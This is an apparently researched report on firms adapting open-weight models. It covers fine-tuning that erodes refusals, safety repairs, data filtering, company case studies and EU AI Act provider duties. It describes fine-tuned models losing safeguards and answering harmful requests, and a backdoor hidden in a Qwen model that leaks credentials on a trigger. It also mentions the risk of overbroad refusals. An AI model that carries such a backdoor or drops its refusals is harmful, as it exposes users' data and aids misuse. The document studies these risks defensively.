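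The original model had refused only 8.3% of the lending prompts, so the "collapse" to zero that the researchers also describe was a small drop. All the percentages fit a test of just 24 prompts, which would mean that refusals fell from two to none and biased replies rose from 16 to 23. The rise in biased replies is the more convincing result, and general safety tests would have missed it.

The second case was a clinical assistant, a Llama 3.2 3B model trained on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. It began to answer questions about how to make illegal drugs. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record, it repeated a stock sentence about regulations, neither refusing nor helping.

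### Restoring the refusals

The provider of an open-weight model never sees the fine-tuned copy, so the deploying firm has to find and repair this damage itself. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI list the unintended loss of safeguards during harmless fine-tuning as an accident risk, separate from misuse, in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

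One remedy is to include some harmful requests, answered with refusals, in the training examples. Microsoft did this with R1, but its test doesn't separate the effect of those examples from that of the rest of the training. The evidence is clearer for guard models, since adding general safety data to DynaGuard's business rules improved its results on ordinary harms. The airline would also need examples close to the line between acceptable and harmful requests, such as a question about packing a hunting knife, answered helpfully, and a request for help hiding one in hand baggage, answered with a refusal. Without them, the training may teach the model to refuse anything that mentions knives.

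Seth and colleagues compared three other kinds of repair. A weight patch subtracts an ordinary model's weights from those of a version with extra safety training, then adds the difference to the firm's fine-tuned model. This takes seconds. Protected training repeats the firm's fine-tuning with a constraint that limits how much it weakens the model's refusals, which takes hours and requires the original training data. The third method trains the fine-tuned model away from a set of harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused.

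| Model and training subject | Original | After fine-tuning | Weight patch | Protected training | Training against harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

Nine of the 12 repaired models refused more than the original did. That may be an improvement, but a model that refused everything would score 100, so a firm would have to check how these models treat harmless requests before using one. The table shows the best result for each kind of repair, and several other protected-training methods did barely better than no protection when the researchers tried them on different model families.

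Attempts to repair a model's safety can also damage it. On the clinical assistant, a full-strength weight patch cut refusals to 13.5% and the medical exam score to 20.7%. A more selective patch, which changed only some of the model's layers, left the exam score intact and raised HarmBench refusals from 57.5% to 72.0%, recovering about half of the refusals lost in training. The credit-risk assistant also improved, but even after two repairs, 83.3% of its replies to the lending prompts contained biased justifications, a higher share than before the firm-style training.

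In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues at Ohio State University (2026) measure how the original model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, then edit the fine-tuned model's weights so that harmful requests push its activity the same way. When they tried a simplified version on a medical model derived from Llama 2, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 31% to 4%. Before the repair, the medical model had already refused every harmful request in a plain test, so a firm that tested only with plain requests would have seen nothing wrong.

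A firm can patch a model's weights only if it has access to them. If it fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's service, it can change the training examples, put filters around the tuned model and test it, but can't patch it. Patching also takes skill, because someone has to choose the strength of a patch and notice when it is too strong. The free licence for Lexsi's library covers research and audits but prohibits commercial exploitation, so a company may have to pay before it can use the library to repair a product.

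A separate guard model avoids some of these difficulties, since fine-tuning the main model doesn't alter it. If a guard catches 89% of harmful requests, as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did in the test by Waibl and colleagues, and its mistakes are independent of the main model's, about 1.4% of harmful requests would get past both the guard and the original clinical model, which complied with 13%. After fine-tuning, the main model complied with 42.5%, so about 4.7% would get past both. That total is still low, but it is more than three times what it was before fine-tuning. In practice the two models would probably fail on some of the same requests, so the true figures would be higher.

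Whatever repair the airline chooses, it has to run the same test on the original, fine-tuned and repaired models. One public test isn't enough. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, a similar set. Fraser and colleagues found that the same model can produce different results on the same test, because models choose their words partly at random. The airline should therefore repeat each test several times with the settings it uses for passengers, and add harmful and harmless requests from its own business. It should also read some of the answers. One model in their study "fulfilled" a request for hate speech with an essentially harmless reply, while another's reply was highly toxic.

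### When the firm fine-tunes its guard model

Fine-tuning a guard model can undo its safety training, even when the data is harmless. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. IBM's Granite Guardian went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none, and WildGuard went from 35% to 5%. Llama Guard 3 also changed internally, but less severely.

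The researchers suggest that guard models are fragile because what these models learn about harm is concentrated in a few internal patterns. When the researchers added a penalty for training changes that disturbed those patterns, Granite Guardian kept a refusal rate of 75%.

These results are a warning, but the danger for a firm like Roblox is smaller than they suggest. The test had only 20 harmful prompts, and software scored the answers by looking for keywords, so a guard model could score zero merely because the form of its labels had changed. After the training, none of Granite Guardian's answers contained harmful content. Alpaca consists of general instructions, whereas a firm would normally train a guard on labelled examples of what to block and allow, as Roblox did. Roblox's mixed results on public tests suggest that even then, the firm should check that the guard still recognises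 ordinary harms.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Repairs help only if the firm wants the safeguard back. Providers of open-weight models also worry about people who don't, and a safeguard that disappears after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples offers little protection against them. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute took a different approach and tested whether a model would stay safe if it had never learned the dangerous material.

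Researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, after filtering out documents related to biological weapons. They used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents. The strict version of the filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept nearly half. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

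The researchers measured the effect with questions about biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Many of these questions could be guessed from the answer choices, and picking the longest of the four was right 46% of the time. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer without being shown the question. They also used a harder format that never presents the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

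The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text of the kind the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add to a finished model, generally failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which is closer to what a business might do. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects didn't rise, but circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of those subjects, quickly stopped working.

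Three hundred million tokens is a lot for an amateur, but it is only about 0.05% of the text the models were first trained on. Someone with far more computing power and text on the subject might still teach it to them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) accepts that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make removing them burdensome.

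The filtering had little effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, common sense, reading, and school and college biology. But the models were small and far from the best of their size, so it is uncertain whether a leading model would lose as little performance.

The main weakness of filtering is that the model can still use information supplied in the prompt. When the prompt included a relevant scientific abstract, filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering resisted more kinds of attack than either method did alone. No combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

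Filtering also doesn't help with the airline's problem. It removes knowledge, but refusal is a learned behavior, and almost any model that can write a polite email can write a fraudulent one. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. Results also depend on how developers do the filtering, and one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call the available protections for open-weight models immature.

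### What a durable safeguard takes from deployers

Most firms would not notice the effect of a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. A bank or a game forum doesn't need its model to know how viruses spread through the air, and it could still retrain the model's tone, rules and refusals. On this view, the filter blocks a narrow class of knowledge, and firms can still adapt the model in every other way.

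The class is less narrow for a company that develops gene therapies. Its staff might ask its model which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is a question in the researchers' test. Casper and colleagues say the filter removed many harmless documents. The tests of general ability don't show how much this would hurt specialists, because O'Brien and colleagues left out virology and medical genetics, which they said overlap too much with the dangerous material.

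Fine-tuning wouldn't easily solve this problem, because the safeguard would resist the company's training as it would an attacker's. The 300 million tokens that failed to restore the knowledge came from two passes through a collection of scientific text on these subjects, and a small biotechnology firm may have less text than that.

The company could put the relevant papers in the filtered model's prompt each time, and the model would be able to use them. This is slower and more expensive than using a model that already knows the field, and it helps only if the company can find the right paper. Adding circuit breaking would make the model safer against attackers, but it would also prevent this workaround. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material, but an open-weight provider has no way to restrict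 that access to trusted users.

Cybersecurity is harder still, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model trained without material about attacks would have been of little use to Hugging Face's investigators. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit such capabilities. Bengio and colleagues add a commercial obstacle, since customers value strong coding ability, which is also useful for attacks.

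A specialist firm may not be able to find out what its model lacks. Casper and colleagues point out that providers often don't publish how much data they filtered. The gene-therapy company would therefore have to test candidate models on questions from its own laboratory before choosing one.

Refusals that survived all later training would affect many more firms. A model with such refusals would keep its protections when the airline fine-tuned it on baggage replies, but a hospital couldn't retrain it to discuss overdoses, and nobody could have retrained R1 to discuss Tiananmen Square. This conflict is still mostly hypothetical, because the methods for making refusals last don't work well enough. In the comparison by Seth and colleagues, one technique designed to resist tampering barely helped. For ordinary firms, protected training seems the better compromise, since it preserves refusals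 by default and lets the firm decide which ones to change. But it doesn't protect against someone who chooses not to use it, so it can't replace filtering for knowledge as dangerous as how to make a biological weapon.

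## Companies that moved to open-weight models in 2026

The gene-therapy company would want open weights to alter its model, but many firms choose open-weight models because they cost less. In 2026 Revolut, a digital bank based in London, moved most of its engineers' AI use to a Chinese open-weight model. SAP, a German maker of business software, replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with cheaper ones. These moves could show whether firms that gain the ability to change a model use that ability for safety.

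### Revolut's coding assistant

Revolut gave its engineers Google's Gemini in January 2026 and later added Anthropic's Claude Code, with a monthly budget of $300 per engineer. According to Xataka's *Revolut pasa de Claude Code o Codex*, the budget ran out before the end of the month. In April the bank began running GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from Z.ai, for about 2,000 engineers, and later moved to GLM-5.3. Engineers can still use closed models for the hardest problems. A router sends requests involving images to other models because GLM handles only text.

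David Abitbol, who runs Revolut's AI infrastructure, gave cost as the main reason. Some engineers had been spending $1,000 to $10,000 a month with little visible return. With its own capacity, the bank pays a flat rate. TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* quotes him as saying, "we don't have any bill shock at the end of the month".

Abitbol says that Revolut now pays a tenth of what it used to pay Anthropic and OpenAI. Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa* cites an analysis that found this figure leaves out cloud services, staff and monitoring. As a rough calculation, if all 2,000 engineers had used their full $300, Revolut would have paid $600,000 a month. It runs GLM on 56 NVIDIA B200 processors, which would cost $1.7 million to $2.2 million to buy, according to an estimate in CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely*.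 Spread over three years, that is $47,000 to $61,000 a month, or about a tenth of the old budget. The salaries of five infrastructure engineers might double the cost, but Revolut would still save a lot.

Revolut also reports that its engineers spend 60% less time writing code. But it lifted token limits when it changed models, and Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese* notes that the bank has not fully separated the effects of the two changes.

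Accounts differ slightly on who hosts the model. Xataka reports that Revolut uses its own infrastructure or a provider in the European Union or the United States, while CzechCrunch says the model runs on dedicated chips in the United States. Abitbol has not said whether the bank owns or rents the chips. Either way, no code or prompts go to Z.ai. Abitbol gives this as his answer to worries about using a Chinese model in a regulated bank, but it does not address how the model behaves.

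Revolut changed the model, though apparently only to make it faster and cheaper. It compressed the weights to a four-bit format, which uses about 40% less processor capacity than an eight-bit one, and limited the model's input to 256,000 tokens. After several months of tuning, the wait for the first word of a reply fell from more than ten seconds to less than two.

Revolut has not said whether it fine-tuned GLM or tested its refusals after compressing it. Perplexity's retrained R1 began refusing political questions again when compressed to eight bits per weight, so a test at four bits would be worthwhile. A coding assistant for employees has lower stakes than a public chatbot, but it can run commands on the bank's systems. Revolut limits that risk by having a person oversee its agents' work and by running them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can use only approved commands.

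### Safeguards around Revolut's other models

Revolut also uses open-weight models on its customers' data. *Revolut on the Inference Frontier*, a customer story by the bank's cloud provider Nebius, describes nine agents that look for money laundering and other financial crime. The agents originally ran on closed models, but costs rose as the bank monitored more activity, so it moved the heaviest reasoning to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that it rents from Nebius for roughly a third of the price. Revolut seems to use Kimi K2.5 unmodified. For customer support, it runs "custom weights" on Nebius' machines, which implies that somebody retrained a model, but Nebius does not say what the training changed.

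Revolut has disclosed more about the safeguards around its models. Its financial-crime agents record their evidence and steps so that staff can replay a decision. In Air Street Press' *How Revolut runs AI at scale*, Nikolay Donets, the bank's head of machine-learning engineering, describes a single gateway between its products and the models they use. Revolut stores every input and output, and other language models score live traffic on 9 to 12 compulsory measures. Staff also read samples of conversations. The bank does not let an AI system make decisions that could change someone's life.

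All of this requires good engineers but not access to weights, and the gateway covers closed models too. Even good engineers can miss a failure. Donets says one of the bank's backup models stopped working and nobody noticed, because the platform monitored only the input and output of the whole chain. If a safety filter failed in the same way, harmful messages could get through while every chart looked normal.

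Revolut seems to have used its control over the weights mainly to save money, and to have relied on software and staff for safety. It may have tested or retrained its models for safety without saying so, since a bank has good reasons not to publish details of its defences.

### What SAP has and has not disclosed

SAP's finance chief, Dominik Asam, said in Reuters' *SAP swaps costly AI models for cheaper alternatives* in October that the company had removed some of the most expensive models from products such as its internal consulting assistant, where cheaper ones still performed well. SAP expects efficiency gains of more than €2 billion over two years. Because SAP charges customers for completed tasks, a cheaper model can increase its profit.

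Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* calls SAP's replacement models open-weight, but Reuters says only that they cost less. SAP uses more than 70 models from providers that include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which also sell cheaper closed models. Some or all of the replacements may be closed, so SAP is a doubtful example of a move to open weights.

SAP has not named the replacement models or said who hosts them, whether it altered them, or what safeguards it added when it switched. Its product announcements are about the platform in general. SAP offers a European cloud service that customers can run in SAP's data centres, on other European infrastructure or on their own premises (SAP, 2026). It also promotes a hub with guardrails for managing AI agents (SAP, 2026), and it announced that it had obtained ISO 42001 certification, which covers how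 an organisation governs its AI (SAP, 2025).

According to Asam, government agencies and companies in regulated industries increasingly exclude models because of their origin. Such a rule can be hard to apply. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a paper from the networking company Cisco, notes that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models build on weights from Alibaba's Qwen. A customer that bans Chinese models would have to decide whether to ban those Nemotron models too.

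### How many firms are moving

Reports differ widely on how far open-weight models have spread, partly because they count different things. *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* (Marchandon) describes a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, which also published figures for the model marketplace OpenRouter. Euronext published earlier OpenRouter figures from the bank Citi. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) gives figures for Vercel's gateway, which software developers use to reach many models. IT Brew interviewed executives and an economist at Ramp, a company that handles business expenses.

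| What was counted | Result for open-weight models | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 34% in January 2026, 65% in June, 72% in September | Firms that buy from a provider directly or run their own models |
| Spending on OpenRouter | 27% in September 2026 | The same firms |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway | 7% in December 2025, 56% in August 2026 | Everyone who doesn't use the gateway |
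| Plans of 500 executives at firms with over $1 billion in revenue | Nearly 60% expect to use more over the next year | How much they use now, and whether they carry out the plan |
| Business spending seen by Ramp | "Marginal but meaningful" growth | Firms that don't use Ramp |

Open-weight models have a smaller share of spending than of tokens mostly because they are cheaper. Capgemini found that open-weight tokens cost 87% less on average. At that discount, 72% of the tokens would account for about 25% of the spending, close to the 27% that Capgemini reports.

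Download counts are an even poorer measure of production use. Revolut needs only one copy of GLM-5.3 for 2,000 engineers, while a student can download 20 models and never use them again.

IT Brew found in its interviews that open-weight models are "far from the norm" in business, though more popular in highly regulated industries. Scott Likens of the consulting firm PwC said that clients often ask about them but that he did not yet see them in use at scale. Of two software companies, SmartBear was still testing where open-weight models would save money, and Smartsheet mostly used models from Anthropic and Amazon because it cared more about getting products to market quickly than about cost. OpenRouter's high percentages are consistent with this because its users have already chosen a service for switching between models.

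Executives' opinions may be changing. Computer Weekly's *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI* reports that in 2025 Capgemini surveyed 1,607 executives at firms of similar size, and three-quarters preferred proprietary models. But the 2026 survey asked different questions, and a firm can prefer closed models while planning to use more open ones. Half of the executives in the 2026 survey said they would keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the price.

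Capgemini's 2025 report also listed obstacles to open-weight models, including a greater need for technical skill, according to LeMagIT's *IA : les dirigeants préfèrent les modèles propriétaires*. A firm can avoid much of that need by renting a hosted model. For example, the hosting company Featherless offers GLM-5.2 for a flat $7,500 a month, according to *Featherless launches fixed-fee GLM 5.2 private cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026). A customer that only connects its software to such a service hasn't changed the model, and most traffic on OpenRouter presumably also goes to models the customer hasn't changed. A firm can therefore move all its work to open-weight models and remain at level 1.

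Hardware requirements are another reason for companies to rent access to a model rather than run one themselves. For *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, the Belgian research institute imec gave several models 64 coding tasks. A model small enough to run on one processor solved about a third of them, while a leading closed model solved 40 of the 64. The largest open-weight model tested matched the closed one but needed a machine with eight B200 processors.

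### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's objection

In July 2026 this trend became a political issue. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best American ones. A week later, officials in Washington were discussing a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026). On July 24 a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which asked policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. By August 3 more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including SAP, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

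The signatories argue that open weights let organisations control their own data, "evaluate and adapt models to their own needs", and run them wherever they like. The best argument for this is that customers of closed models depend on decisions they can't influence. In June, according to Digitalic, a decision by the American government cut off access to Anthropic's most advanced models for almost three weeks. Nobody could have switched off a copy of GLM on Revolut's machines. Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself when hosted models refused to help with its investigation. The signatories add that anyone can examine an open model, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

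The main weakness in this argument is that it describes what firms could do rather than what they have done. Few firms have the skill to examine a model of this size, and Revolut's published changes concern cost and speed. Firms that can adapt a model can also remove its safeguards.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they become more capable, because nobody can revoke or update released weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. If a provider discovers that its closed model can help people attack hospitals' computer systems, it can retrain the model or withdraw it for everyone. With an open-weight model, the provider can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one. Guillaume Princen, who heads Anthropic's international business, said that open-weight models carry "more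 risk by definition", according to Cybernews. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that how openly a provider releases a model should depend on a rigorous risk assessment.

The letter's signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. NVIDIA adds that misuse is not unique to open models, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were closed. That attack shows that keeping weights secret doesn't guarantee safety, but it isn't evidence that releasing them is safer. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, told Cybernews that people can fix the flaws in open models because everyone can see them. Attackers won't install those fixes, though, so they help only the users who do.

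Amodei's argument is convincing for models that would give attackers a serious new capability. But "by definition" is too strong in ordinary cases, since a bank that runs a modest open model behind good controls may well be safer than one that gives a closed model free access to its systems.

Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* argues that more models on Azure give Microsoft's customers less reason to use rival platforms. OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well, since they sell mostly closed models but signed the letter. However, Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* points out that neither joined the alliance NVIDIA founded three days later to develop shared security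 tools.

### What the firm has to do for itself

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both signed the letter, published guidance on the risks companies take on with open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two firms warn that a company running such a model on its own infrastructure may have to supply controls that a provider would otherwise handle.

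They recommend that a company first check where its model file came from, because someone may have altered the model before the company received it. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery showed how easy this can be by using a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in an open-weight Qwen model. When the model was running as a coding agent and encountered a particular trigger, it output the project's credentials. A firm that didn't know the trigger could run thousands of ordinary tests without detecting the backdoor.

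Cryptographic signing lets a firm detect such a substitution. The publisher calculates a short fingerprint of the model's files, which would change if anyone altered a single weight, and signs it with a secret key. The firm then calculates the fingerprint of its own copy and uses the publisher's public key to check it against the signed one. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents signing as a way to establish trust between model producers and users. If a model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise the firm to record the model's integrity as an open risk.

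A valid signature shows that the file is the one the publisher signed, but not that the publisher trained the model well or honestly. Compression changes the file, so a firm in Revolut's position has to check the signature before compressing the model and keep its own record of the new version.

The guidance also warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting how well it does its work. This agrees with the evidence from R1 1776 and the clinical assistant, so a firm has to repeat its safety tests after each change. NVIDIA has since released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools it developed with Microsoft and others to measure and reduce these risks. A related public ranking compares models on both harmful and legitimate requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. The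 tools came out on December 1, so it is too early to know whether firms without specialists can use them.

Because retraining may be too slow to counter a new threat, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend filters on inputs and outputs, limits on access and the number of requests, and human oversight. They also advise firms to watch for newly reported vulnerabilities and for changes to the sites that distribute the models they use. Revolut has described its access limits, monitoring and human review, but has not said whether it verified GLM's files. SAP has described none of these steps for its replacement models.

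An engineer can check a signature in minutes, and a hosting company can do it for a customer. Testing refusals takes more expertise, of the kind many firms lacked when they used earlier safety tools.

### A tool that needs the weights

vLLM-Hook, a free tool from IBM, lets developers inspect and steer a model's internal operations. It works with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Firms can put filters and access limits around any model, but they can't use vLLM-Hook on closed models because customers don't have access to the internals.

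IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* gives the example of an invented bank whose assistant recommends the bank's products to clients but names a rival's similar product in 1% of cases. The bank's developers would give examples of the error to vLLM-Hook, a tool that would identify the connections in the model that seem to cause it. The tool could then adjust the model's behaviour as the model runs, at what one of the tool's developers calls "almost no additional cost".

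The example is about accuracy, but the same kind of access can also improve safety. The Ohio State researchers, for instance, used it to restore refusals in fine-tuned models. IBM doesn't report how often its tool finds the right connections or what else changes when it adjusts them, so a bank would have to repeat its other tests after each correction.

A firm that rents an open-weight model can use vLLM-Hook only if the hosting company installs it or gives the firm control of the machine. A firm that runs its own model needs someone who can interpret the tool's output. IBM says that several businesses use vLLM-Hook but names only one, the AI start-up KRNEL, which probably has far more of that expertise than a typical bank or airline.

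## European Union rules for firms that modify a model

A firm that alters a model for use in the European Union can take on some of its maker's legal duties. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks competently, and for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Both sets of rules put most duties on a "provider", and a deploying firm can become one. For a model, this depends mainly on how much computing the firm used to change it, and for a high-risk system, on what the firm changed and what it uses the system for.

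### The one-third test

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk", a class meant for the most advanced models, must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication).

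The Act recognises that modifying a model can produce a new one, but doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission proposed this threshold in its draft and kept it after a public consultation, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick.

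A firm that does not know how much computing the original training took, and cannot estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². These fixed thresholds will usually be stricter than thresholds based on the actual amount, because most models in each class took more computing than the minimum for that class.

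A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the firm takes on the extra duties for such models and must also notify the Commission within two weeks.

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's service, it may be unclear which of them has modified the model. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

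When a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider apparently remains responsible for the model's compliance, even though it had no part in the change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) draws this inference but sees an exception for firms that market the modified model under their own name or trademark. If it is right about the exception, a company like Sakana, which sells its retrained Kimi K2.6 as Namazu, could become a provider by offering it in the EU, however little computing the retraining took.

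A firm can become a model's provider even without changing the model. This happens if a developer supplies its model outside the EU and clearly rules out use in the EU, but the firm builds the model into a product and sells that product there.

### Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

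The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose the airline downloads a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The airline fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, or about 200,000 customer conversations of 500 tokens each.

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
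- One-third threshold: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- The airline's fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The airline is below the threshold by a factor of 50,000, so the 30% error the Commission allows in estimates would make no difference. If the airline knew nothing about the original training and had to use the fixed threshold, it would still be below it by a factor of about 7,000.

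The number of parameters doesn't change, so it cancels out. The airline would have to train on a third as many tokens as the developer did, or 5 trillion. Microsoft retrained DeepSeek-R1 on about 460,000 examples. If R1's original training also took 15 trillion tokens, those examples would have needed to average about 11 million tokens each to reach the threshold.

For models with systemic risk, the count includes computing used to generate private synthetic data, even data the firm throws away. If a firm generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computing used to generate all 100. This could raise the total a lot for firms that generate and filter their own examples, though it is unlikely to do so by a factor of thousands.

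A firm that only changes settings or writes its own rules uses no training compute. Retraining a guard model is also unlikely to make a firm the provider of a general-purpose model, because the Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. The one-third test therefore matters mostly to firms that retrain their main model, and few of them will reach it. The Commission acknowledges this and describes the test as primarily forward-looking, since firms may use more compute for modifications in future.

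### When a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system

Article 26 of the Act requires a firm that deploys a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions for use. Suppose the airline also buys software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use. If the instructions require a certain filter to stay on, the airline can't switch it off just because it blocks too much.

The airline takes on the provider's duties if it goes further than the provider planned. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an official copy of that part of the Act, lists three ways this can happen:

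1. The firm puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the definition quoted in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

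The table applies these rules to the airline.

| What the airline does | Provider of a general-purpose model? | Provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts a setting in the recruitment software, as the instructions allow | No | No |
| Retrains the recruitment software on its own past hiring decisions | Not below the one-third threshold | Probably, unless the vendor planned for it |
| Fine-tunes its customer-service model on baggage questions | Not below the one-third threshold | No |
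| Uses its unmodified customer-service assistant to rank job applicants | No | Yes |

If the airline used its customer-service assistant to rank job applicants, it would take on far more duties than if it fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens, even though ranking applicants requires no training compute. It would have to show that the assistant meets all the requirements for a high-risk system, and the supplier may never have tested the assistant against those requirements.

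Any unplanned change that affects compliance, for better or worse, counts as a substantial modification. If the airline retrained the recruitment software to stop it from marking down older applicants, the airline could become its provider.

### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force on July 27, 2026. It did not change Article 26, the definition of a substantial modification, or Articles 51 to 55, which set out the duties for general-purpose models. The one-third test appears only in the Commission's guidelines, so the Omnibus did not affect it directly.

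The Omnibus mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but now start 16 months later, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Articles 25 and 26 are among the postponed rules. From December 2, 2026, the Omnibus also bans certain AI systems that generate sexual images, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

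| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Fines for breaching those duties, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
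| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices |

The Omnibus also rewrote Article 25 to help firms that become providers. The original provider must give them the technical documentation they need, tell them about known limitations and failures, and let them test the system where necessary. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier of general-purpose chatbots can therefore avoid them by adding a sentence to its terms, and a customer that ignores that sentence has to comply without the supplier's help.

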